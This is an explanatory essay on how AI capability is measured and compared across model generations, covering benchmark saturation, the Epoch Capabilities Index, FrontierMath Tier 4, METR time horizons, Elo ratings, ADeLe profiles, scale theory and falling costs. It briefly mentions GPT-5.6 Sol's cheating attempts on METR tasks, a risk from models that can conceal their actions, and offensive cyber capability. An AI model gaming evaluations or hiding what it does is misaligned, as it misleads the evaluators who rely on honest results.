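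Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible causes of a general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance, on which models score high if they are relatively good at computer use and other multi-step tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents and is slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

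### Capability and power

A system's power to affect the world depends on its capability, but also on what it can access, how fast it works, how many copies are running and what people use it for. One risk that Anthropic assesses arises when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and is at least moderately able to act on its own and conceal what it does. Reliance and access depend on how the system is deployed, so a company can increase both without changing the model.

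AISI judged that Opus 5 can attack small business networks with weak security once it is inside them. The simulations gave the model a starting point in the network and had no defenders responding to the attack. The model might achieve far less from outside the network or against an active security team.

Speed and numbers can change a system's effects by orders of magnitude. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of the tasks it receives. Ten copies that each attempt 20 tasks a day complete

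$$10 \times 20 \times 0.4 = 80\ \text{tasks a day.}$$

If the developer runs 10,000 copies on hardware twice as fast, they complete 160,000 tasks a day, and the success rate is still 40%.

The boundary is less clear when copies work together. If a hundred copies divide a large task and combine their results, the group may solve a problem that no single copy could. That arrangement is part of the harness $h$ and the compute budget $b$, so it changes the measured level of the system. Extra copies that work on separate tasks increase only its power. Speed also affects the level when a task has a deadline, as the protein project did.

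Growing use of AI is weak evidence that models are becoming more capable. If a developer rents out more copies of the same model every month, that model's influence grows while its test scores stay the same.

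## Scales that hold many generations of models

To follow capability over several years, an evaluator needs a scale on which both the first and last models in a series get meaningful scores. A single benchmark rarely provides one. Epoch AI describes three stages that a benchmark goes through. At first, models are so weak that they all score about zero, or about 25% if they can guess among four options. In the middle stage, better models get better scores. In the last stage, called saturation, models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them.

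*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to show progress between two models. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a much easier test of which noun a pronoun refers to.

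### From 5% to 97.6% on different problems

Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models. The first models tested, in November 2024, solved fewer than 2% of the problems. When newer models began to do better, Epoch AI added a harder set called Tier 4. Most of its 50 problems condense several weeks of work by a professor or postdoctoral researcher into a question whose answer a program can check.

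When FrontierMath Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. All models together had solved three problems, and Epoch AI wrote that some of the others might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

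The problems changed between those two scores. In June 2026, after an audit, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, leaving 43. Two of these are public and don't normally count towards the score, so Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of 41 problems. Each problem is worth 2.4 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and 90.2% in henry's report, a difference of one problem.

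Scores on the original problems were already rising before the problems were corrected. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, up from an earlier record of 19%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. The correction then raised scores without any new model. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's compilation of figures from several leaderboards, lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on the original problems and 72.5% on the corrected ones.

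The correction can explain nearly all of this jump only in an extreme case. GPT-5.5's score of 35% means that it solved 17 of the original 48 private problems. If none of those 17 were among the seven problems that Epoch AI removed, its score would rise to 17 of 41, or 41%. If it also gained a point on all twelve corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. Different settings or luck probably contributed too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

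A similar calculation applies to the longer comparison. No model had solved more than three problems at the launch, so with the same answers and twelve extra points, none would have had more than 15 of 41, or 37%. The best score therefore rose by at least 60 percentage points, though perhaps not by the 93 that the two published figures suggest. This calculation doesn't account for a change recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process and produce on each problem to ten times its previous level, because more and more models were reaching it. Measuring how much of the rise came from better models would require running a model from July 2025 on the corrected problems with the higher limit.

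Epoch AI says that the two versions rank models similarly, but that all models score higher on the second. A reader can therefore still use the old results to tell which of two models did better, but shouldn't combine old and new scores in one trend line.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models might have had an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of one. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI held back, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

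Epoch AI has since added a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Because the same model scores at the top of one mathematics test and near the bottom of another, a longer record of progress has to connect the two tests.

### Joining benchmarks with the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks overlap in time, so some models score above zero on a new test without getting everything right on an old one. These models' results link the two tests. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind use these links to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method resembles item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams.

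They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The curve flattens at both ends, so the formula allows for saturation. A model that goes from 0 to 1 units above the difficulty gains 23 points, but one that goes from 4 to 5 units above gains only about one point, which is less than one problem on Tier 4.

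To see how the links work, suppose that both tests have a slope of 1 and that three models have the following invented scores.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 88% | not taken |
| Bridging | 95% | 26% |
| New | not taken | 73% |

Turning the formula around gives the distance between a model and a test from the score $s$:

$$C_m - D_b = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The calculation then takes five steps:

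1. Put the easy test at 0.
2. The bridging model's 95% on the easy test gives $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$, so its capability is about 2.9.
3. Its 26% on the hard test gives $\ln(0.26/0.74) \approx -1.0$. The hard test is therefore about one unit above the bridging model, at about 4.
4. The old model's 88% on the easy test gives $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2.0$, so its capability is about 2.
5. The new model's 73% on the hard test gives $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1.0$, so it is about one unit above that test, at about 5.

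The old and new models are three units apart, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that the old model would get about 12% on the hard test and the new one about 99% on the easy test. An evaluator who can still run both models can check these predictions.

In this example, the new model's position depends entirely on the bridging model. If the bridging model had scored 97% on the easy test instead of 95%, its capability would be about 3.5, and the hard test and the new model would both move up by half a unit. Those two percentage points on a nearly saturated test would widen the measured gap between the old and new models from 3.0 to 3.5.

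Real data contain more links, but the overlap is still sparse. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, but they had 1,324, fewer than one in five. Overlap is especially thin at the top, where few models do well on the newest benchmarks. Most of the scores there lie on the flat part of the curve, so Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* pointed out that the index left out models from before 2023. To include them, Epoch AI would need older benchmarks on which both those models and some later ones had been tested.

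With this much data, a computer can also estimate the slopes. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjust them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. They don't give the program release dates or amounts of training compute, so the rise in the leading models' capabilities over time comes from the scores and not from an assumption about progress.

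Epoch AI applies the same formula to newer data in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, estimates a range of plausible values for each model as well as a single figure. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, so no model's value rests entirely on tests that are far too easy or too hard for it. The *Methodology* also compares two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, that have the same difficulty but different slopes. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same rise in score can therefore reflect almost three times as much change in ECI on one benchmark as on another.

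### What an ECI value means

The scores don't determine the zero point of the scale or the size of its unit. In the example above, adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score, because the formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes would not change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fix the zero point and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

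A single ECI value therefore means nothing by itself. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5, or four-fifths of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues suggest reading their scale the same way, in jumps between models that people have used. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o1-mini 2.16 and GPT-5 2.65, so o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. Two equal jumps may not be equal gains in capability.

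Old values can also change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the fit uses all the data at once, so a new model or benchmark can slightly shift the values of models that haven't been retested. Suppose a fourth model scores 90% on the easy test and 35% on the hard one. Its scores alone would imply a difficulty of about 2.8 for the hard test, instead of 4.0. If the fit gives the two bridging models equal weight, the hard test ends up near 3.4, and the example's original new model drops from 5.0 to 4.4 even though its test scores are the same. ECI values are therefore best compared within a single edition of the index.

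Small differences may not mean much even within one edition. Epoch AI put Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, with a 90% interval of 151.3 to 155.1, and the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 155.1, with an interval of 153.0 to 157.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

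The ECI is also limited by the faults of its benchmarks and by its assumption that one number can describe a model. Developers can train for a well-known benchmark, and many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses. The results also depend on how the benchmarks are chosen and divided. Ho and colleagues note that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight without adding information. Still, their formula predicts most scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

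Some of the misses reflect the distinctive profile of Claude models, which are stronger at coding than at vision. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra is two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but three points behind it on the software engineering index, so the trend in the general index may differ from the trend in the skill a reader cares about.

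### Measuring difficulty in human time

METR's time horizon takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of from other models' scores. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. For some tasks it has only an estimate. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

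$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ controls how fast that chance falls each time the task doubles in length. The model's time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the ECI's, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. METR also fits a separate slope for each model, whereas the ECI has one for each benchmark.

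A model with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.7 has a 50% chance of succeeding on tasks that take a person four hours, about 80% on tasks that take one hour, and about 20% on tasks that take sixteen. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is one hour for this model. This second figure is the more relevant one for a user who needs dependable work. Both figures measure how long the tasks take a person. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person all afternoon.

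Time horizons are measured in units of time, which have a meaning outside AI, unlike ECI points. A new model's results don't change an old model's time horizon, but METR can still change old values by revising its tasks, the times it records for humans or its method of fitting the curve. A time horizon of four hours applies only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and are usually marked automatically.

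Time horizons become unreliable when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks. The point where its success would fall to 50% then lies beyond the data, and a few results can move it a long way. One example is the very wide interval for GPT-5.6 Sol when its cheating attempts are excluded. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make, since measuring a 200-hour task means finding skilled people who will spend five weeks on it.

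The two scales broadly agree. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability on their scale to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models in METR's data, and checked it on the other 40%. The line accounted for 85% of the variance and gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Single benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, so combining many tests seems to help. FrontierMath alone reached 97%, but from only about ten models. Some agreement is expected because later models do better on both scales. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

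### Ratings from direct contests

Evaluators can also do without scores and compare models in pairs. The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess, where players have wins and losses but no marks out of 100. On some chatbot leaderboards, people see answers from two unnamed models to the same question and vote for the better one. If the models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins is

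$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, and a model 400 points ahead 91% of the time. The zero is arbitrary, as in the ECI, but the unit is defined by the odds of winning, so a 400-point lead always means odds of ten to one.

Intermediate models again provide the links, so a leaderboard can cover many generations. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. The ratings have no maximum, because a better model can still beat the current best.

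A contest between very unequal models gives little information about how far apart they are. A 97% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 600 points and a 99% win rate to a lead of about 800, so a handful of votes can move the estimate by 200 points. If voters can't tell which of two very capable models gave the better answer, the win rate moves towards 50% and the ratings show little difference between the models. Harder questions or more expert voters might reveal a larger one. Old ratings can also change when a leaderboard fits all its votes together, since each new vote is evidence about both models.

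Ratings also depend on the voters' tastes, and voters may prefer a longer or friendlier answer to a more accurate one. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that winning chances give Elo a real unit, but that the unit means nothing outside contests. If one student's chance of outscoring another on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, it doesn't follow that the student has gained one unit of mathematical ability each time. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

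### Rating what each question demands

ADeLe (Annotated-Demand-Levels), developed by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, rates the difficulty of questions against written descriptions. The developers chose 18 dimensions on which a question can be demanding, such as logical reasoning, attention, and knowledge of the natural sciences, and described levels 0 to 5 for each. In an academic subject, level 1 is elementary school, level 3 is high school, and level 5 is graduate study or beyond. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every dimension, and the developers compared a sample of its ratings with human ones.

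The developers next gave the questions to 21 models. For each dimension, they selected the questions whose level on that dimension was at least as high as on any other, and fitted a curve of success rate against level. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it gets half of these questions right. For example, a model that answers most high-school questions in natural science and half of the undergraduate ones has an ability of about 4 in that dimension. Each model gets a profile of 18 numbers, which can show that one model reasons better and another knows more.

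A model's profile depends on its own answers and on the ratings of the questions, so it doesn't change when someone tests more models. This is its main advantage over the ECI for comparing figures from different years. The profile would change if the developers replaced the questions or used a different language model to rate them.

The method has trouble with models that are strong in one area and weak in another. Suppose a physics problem requires level 4 in reasoning and level 3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. A model that reasons very well but knows little physics will probably fail it. ADeLe records this as a failure at level 4 in reasoning and leaves the question out when it estimates the model's knowledge, even though lack of knowledge was the actual weakness.

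The scale can go beyond 5, but no question in the first version is rated above 5. At least one of the 21 models has passed that level on every dimension, and its score above 5 is extrapolated from how reliably it answers easier questions. All the questions are text-only, and the models had no outside tools. A profile therefore provides little information about a model's ability to operate a computer for several hours, which METR's tasks come closer to measuring.

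Each of these scales needs new, harder material as models improve, or at least judges who can still tell good answers from better ones.

| Scale | What it measures | What fixes its unit | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | The share of a fixed set of items that a model solves | One item in the set | Near zero and near the maximum, and across any change in the items |
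| ECI | A model's position relative to other models across many benchmarks | Two reference models, 20 points apart | Where few models link the benchmarks, or where a model's abilities are very uneven |
| METR's time horizon | The length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate | Hours of skilled human work | Beyond the longest tasks in the set, and on work unlike those tasks |
| Elo rating | How often a model wins against others in direct comparison | The odds of winning, with 400 points for ten to one | Where one side nearly always wins, or where judges can't tell the answers apart |
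| ADeLe profile | The level of demand at which a model succeeds about half the time, in each of 18 dimensions | Written descriptions of the levels | Above level 5, and on tasks that need tools, images or sound |

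## Whether equal steps on a scale are equal gains

To claim that AI progress has sped up is to compare the sizes of two gains. Suppose the leading model's ECI rises by ten points one year and by ten points the next. Progress was steady only if both steps represent the same gain in capability, and a ranking of the models can't show whether they do.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Runners who finish first, second and third may be a second or an hour apart. On an interval scale, equal differences in number represent equal differences in what is measured, but the zero is arbitrary. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so multiples are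 meaningful, and a 20-minute task is twice as long as a 10-minute one.

| Scale | What can change without loss of meaning | The strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change of numbers that keeps the order | A is more capable than B |
| Interval | The zero and the size of the unit | Capability rose twice as much this year as last year |
| Ratio | The size of the unit | A is twice as capable as B |

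A benchmark score is on a ratio scale as a count of the questions a model got right. But most readers want to know about the ability behind the score, and someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

Whether progress slowed can depend on the unit used to measure it. The table gives the GPQA Diamond scores of three OpenAI models in three units. Log-odds are $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, as in the ECI calculation, and questions per error are $\frac{1}{1-s}$, where $s$ is the fraction of questions answered correctly. Seven months separate GPT-4o from o1, and eight months separate o1 from GPT-5.

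| Unit | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5 | Later monthly pace ÷ earlier monthly pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage right | 49 | 76 | 85 | 0.29 |
| Log-odds | −0.04 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Questions per error | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 0.99 |

The models rank in the same order in all three units, but the size of the slowdown differs. Progress slowed by 71% when measured in percentage points, by 57% in log-odds, and hardly at all in questions per error.

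### The argument against equal steps

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (August 2026) that no current measure of AI capability has equal steps.

1. To say that progress is speeding up or slowing down is to compare the sizes of gains, which takes at least an interval scale.
2. Benchmark results establish which of two models is better, but not by how much.
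3. An index such as the ECI gets its intervals from a curve that its makers assumed.
4. A finding that progress is "faster" therefore partly reflects the choice of curve.

The first premise follows from the definitions, so the dispute is about the next two. Lewis defends the claim that benchmarks give only an order by separating two links, one from a score to the skill that the test measures and one from that skill to whatever people care about. Loose links are enough to preserve an order. If faster footballers tend to be better footballers, then running speed is some evidence about who is better, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't a 10% better footballer. To preserve the relative sizes of differences, both links have to be almost exact. The links may also be nonlinear in different ways for different uses. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters most, since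 one that works 99% of the time is nearly useless, whereas a system that made scientific breakthroughs in 1% of its attempts would already be valuable.

Whether two gains count as equal depends on the assumed curve. If a model's score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two gains are equal, at one unit each, on the logistic curve behind the ECI. On a straight line between 0% and 100%, the gains are 23 points and 15 points, so the second is about a third smaller. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and found little reason in the data to prefer either, as the logistic curve accounted for 86.4% of the variance in scores and the straight line for 86.8%.

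Lewis regards this choice as a fairly minor problem because it changes the gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad picture. A more serious problem is the assumption that benchmark curves differ only in position and steepness. If capability had almost stopped rising, but each new benchmark was only slightly harder than the last and covered a narrower range of ability, small gains would produce large jumps in score. The statistical fit can distinguish this situation from real progress only because it assumes the shape of the curve. Without that assumption, the method becomes something like Mokken scaling, which recovers only the order of the models.

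School testing has the same problem. An eight-year-old and a fourteen-year-old can't usefully sit the same exam, so testers who want to follow children's progress use vertical scaling, which joins tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on how the tests are joined, children's learning appears to speed up or slow down as they get older, and there is little evidence about which is right. Lewis points out that the ECI tries to do the same with much less data. It has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, while a bank of questions for people may hold hundreds of items, each tried on thousands of test-takers.

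Time horizons don't escape the argument, although they come in minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If equal numbers of minutes were equal gains in capability, the step between these two models (426 minutes) would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes). Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that estimates of this length are uncertain. At an 80% success rate, the step was only 40% as large as everything before it. But any quantity that keeps doubling will behave like this sooner or later, since each doubling adds as much as the whole of history up to that point. Counted in doublings, the step looks ordinary:

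$$\log_2\frac{719}{293} \approx 1.3$$

compared with about 8.2 doublings between a horizon of one minute and that of Opus 4.5.

### Michell's challenge to psychometrics

The psychologist Joel Michell had raised the underlying objection against tests of human ability decades earlier. Anyone can check that two rods laid end to end match the length of a third, but there is no comparable way to combine two people's intelligence. Michell argued that whether a mental attribute is a quantity, with differences that stand in definite ratios, is an empirical question, and that psychologists had mostly assumed the answer when they chose their statistical models. IQ testers, for example, turn raw scores into ranks and fit the ranks to a bell curve, and this procedure itself makes the step from 85 to 100 equal to the step from 130 to 145.

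Lewis also recounts a puzzle that Michell raised about item response theory. Suppose each question in a test is perfect, so that everyone above some level of ability answers it correctly and everyone below that level gets it wrong. If one person passes the easiest ten questions and another only the easiest nine, the results rank them without error but don't show how far apart the questions are in difficulty. It is odd that better questions would remove the scale's intervals, and this suggests that the intervals came from the noise. A defender can answer that a person's 70% chance of solving a problem is a fact about their ability, not a flaw in the question. That answer works only if ability really is a matter of probabilities and the variation doesn't come from distractions, ambiguous wording or luck.

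The puzzle applies to AI models to some extent, because a benchmark's curve mixes both kinds of variation. A score of 70% may mean that a model solves every problem with probability 0.7, or that it always solves the same 70% of the problems and never the rest. The ECI treats these as the same result.

### Linearity, minutes and agreement

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear and says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

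In one sense, equal steps on the ECI scale are equal gains. If the assumed curve is right, each point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the model starts. On WeirdML, the 35 points that take a model from 20% to 80% multiply its odds by 16, so ten points multiply them by $16^{10/35} \approx 2.2$. On ARC-AGI, ten points multiply the odds by about 8.4. But these are the odds of answering benchmark questions, and the dispute is over whether equal gains in those odds are equal gains in general capability.

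Some evidence contradicts the claim that a scale's intervals match how impressive people find each advance. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Several notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have softened the surprise, or the data on the older models may be too sparse, but neither explanation shows that the intervals are right.

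Training compute is a better outside check on the scale because it played no part in the fit. Ho and colleagues find that estimated capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and a badly warped scale would be unlikely to produce such a simple relation. But they could measure the slope in only three families of Llama models, with four models in each, and the slopes ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. This evidence is enough to rule out extreme distortions of the scale. Lewis agrees that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power. The scale could still be mildly distorted, and the GPQA Diamond example shows how much even a mild distortion can change a comparison of speeds.

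Another reply is to use units that have meaning outside the test. The essay *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* is as sceptical as Lewis about reading slopes off ordinary benchmarks. If a model suddenly solves 60 more FrontierMath problems, the score alone can't show whether its mathematical ability jumped or it acquired one missing skill that all 60 problems needed. But the essay has fewer objections to "natural" measures such as METR's time horizon, which estimate a real quantity.

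Minutes have a true zero and equal units, so "the horizon doubled in six months" is a meaningful statement about horizons. The doubling time also depends fairly little on which people METR timed. On tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the outsiders it had recruited. If everyone in the study had worked twice as fast, every horizon would be half as long, but the number of doublings between any two models would be the same.

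This reply answers the argument only for someone asking about working time. Someone who wants to know how fast capability is growing still has to choose between equal minutes and equal doublings, because a steady series of doublings looks explosive when plotted in minutes but forms a straight line when plotted in doublings. Lewis prefers doublings, arguing that the time people need rises exponentially with the difficulty of a task. A problem that takes a doctoral student an hour might take an educated adult weeks of study, and few would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. That seems to me to describe how people talk about ability, but a company that pays for labour by the hour could reasonably care about the minutes.

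The remaining reply is that independent measures agree. The equation that connects capability in the fit by Ho and colleagues to METR's time horizons is

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

so that every rise of 0.19 in $C$ doubles the horizon. The equation describes a straight line between $C$ and doublings and, equally well, an exponential curve between $C$ and minutes. It can't say which of the two has the equal steps.

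A high correlation is also a weak test of a scale's intervals. Lewis replaced each model's ECI value with its rank, which discards the intervals, and the ranks still correlated with the original values at about 0.97. METR and Epoch AI also use the same logistic curve and often test the same kinds of skill, so their results might share a distortion. Some people explain the apparent speed-up of 2024 this way. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

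Agreement between thermometers helped physicists measure temperature, but mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree slightly because the liquids expand at different rates, and physicists needed a theory of heat to tell which readings were wrong. There is no comparable theory of AI capability. The agreement between the ECI and time horizons is good evidence that both rank models correctly, and some evidence that neither scale is badly distorted relative to the other.

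### Dates survive a change of scale

Some statements about pace need no intervals at all. Let $F(t)$ be the frontier, the best level that any model has reached by date $t$. The date on which the frontier first reached level $c$ is

$$T(c) = \min\{t : F(t) \ge c\}$$

Now let $g$ be any function that changes the numbers but keeps their order, such as a logarithm. The frontier becomes $g(F(t))$ and the level becomes $g(c)$. Because $g$ keeps the order,

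$$g(F(t)) \ge g(c) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad F(t) \ge c$$

so the frontier reaches the level on the same date as before. If a model $m$ comes out on date $t_m$ with level $C_m$, its lag behind the frontier is $t_m - T(C_m)$. Both terms are dates, and neither depends on $g$.

Rescaling the scores with $g$ can change comparisons of speed. The gain between two dates changes from $F(t_2) - F(t_1)$ to $g(F(t_2)) - g(F(t_1))$, and the ratio of two such gains stays the same for every pair only if $g$ is a straight line. So while a claim like "four months behind" stays true after rescaling, a claim like "twice as fast" can become false.

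An open-weight model that came out in April 2025 and scored 75% on GPQA Diamond would be four months behind OpenAI's models, because o1 was the first of them to score at least that high, in December 2024. The lag would still be four months if the scores were converted to log-odds or to questions per error.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put them about a year behind. The difference of about eight months shows how far open models have caught up only if both estimates ranked models by the same tests. A change of scale that keeps the models in the same order can't alter a lag, but a different mix of benchmarks can reorder them and so change the dates used to calculate it.

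The estimated lag also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the open model had scored 62%. The first OpenAI model in the series to reach that score is still o1, but one could instead estimate when a smooth frontier would have passed 62% between GPT-4o's 49% and o1's 76%. A straight line in percentage points puts the crossing about 3.4 months after GPT-4o, and a straight line in questions per error puts it about 2.1 months after. The estimate therefore depends on the scale, though the crossing always falls between the two releases. A common but riskier shortcut is to divide the gap in scores by the frontier's rate of improvement. If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, a model five points behind is said to be four months behind, which assumes that the frontier rose at that rate throughout the period.

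Lags can also be noisy. The OpenAI series reached 82% with o3 in April 2025 and 85% with GPT-5 in August, so an open model that scores 83% instead of 82% appears to have caught up with the series as of August instead of April. A difference of one percentage point, which might be luck, shortens its lag by four months.

By the same derivation, if no system sets a new record for a year, the frontier is flat for that year on every scale. The OpenAI series also took seven months to get from GPT-4o's score to o1's and eight months to get from there to GPT-5's, whichever scale is used. The dates don't show whether those two periods brought equal gains in capability. For the same reason, a lag that stays at four months doesn't mean that the difference in capability has stayed the same.

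### The price of a fixed level

An evaluator can fix a level of capability and track the price of reaching it, instead of measuring how far the frontier has moved. Prices are on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one is a fifth of another, and whether a model reaches the level depends only on the order of scores. A claim such as "the cheapest model that scores at least 60% costs a fifth as much as the cheapest such model did a year ago" therefore stays true if the capability scale is stretched in any way that preserves that order.

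Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available prices. They kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, and estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
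| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The overall estimate is that cost falls five- to tenfold a year, though the software data are too thin to rule out no fall at all. The rate also depends on the level of performance. Among models grouped by score on GPQA Diamond, cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A single rate hides this difference. It also brings back some of the interval problem, because the estimate assumes a linear relationship between log-odds and the logarithm of cost. The grouped results depend much less on that assumption.

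Technical progress is only part of why prices fall. Sellers may also cut their margins, and chips get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave less room for high margins because anyone can host them, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attribute the remaining price decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. The main estimate is that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year (95% interval 10% to 59%) between January 2025 and July 2026. The study combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores.

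Gundlach and colleagues track the models that offer the best value, whereas Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that a careful buyer would avoid. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, their estimate for GPQA Diamond dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. This can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because the price of the cheapest model above a fixed level in Zhu's data also fell rather slowly, by a factor of 1.6 or 2.3 a year depending on the level. The studies also cover different periods, and Zhu's index misses the price cuts of 2024 and includes the first seven months of 2026, when it didn't fall.

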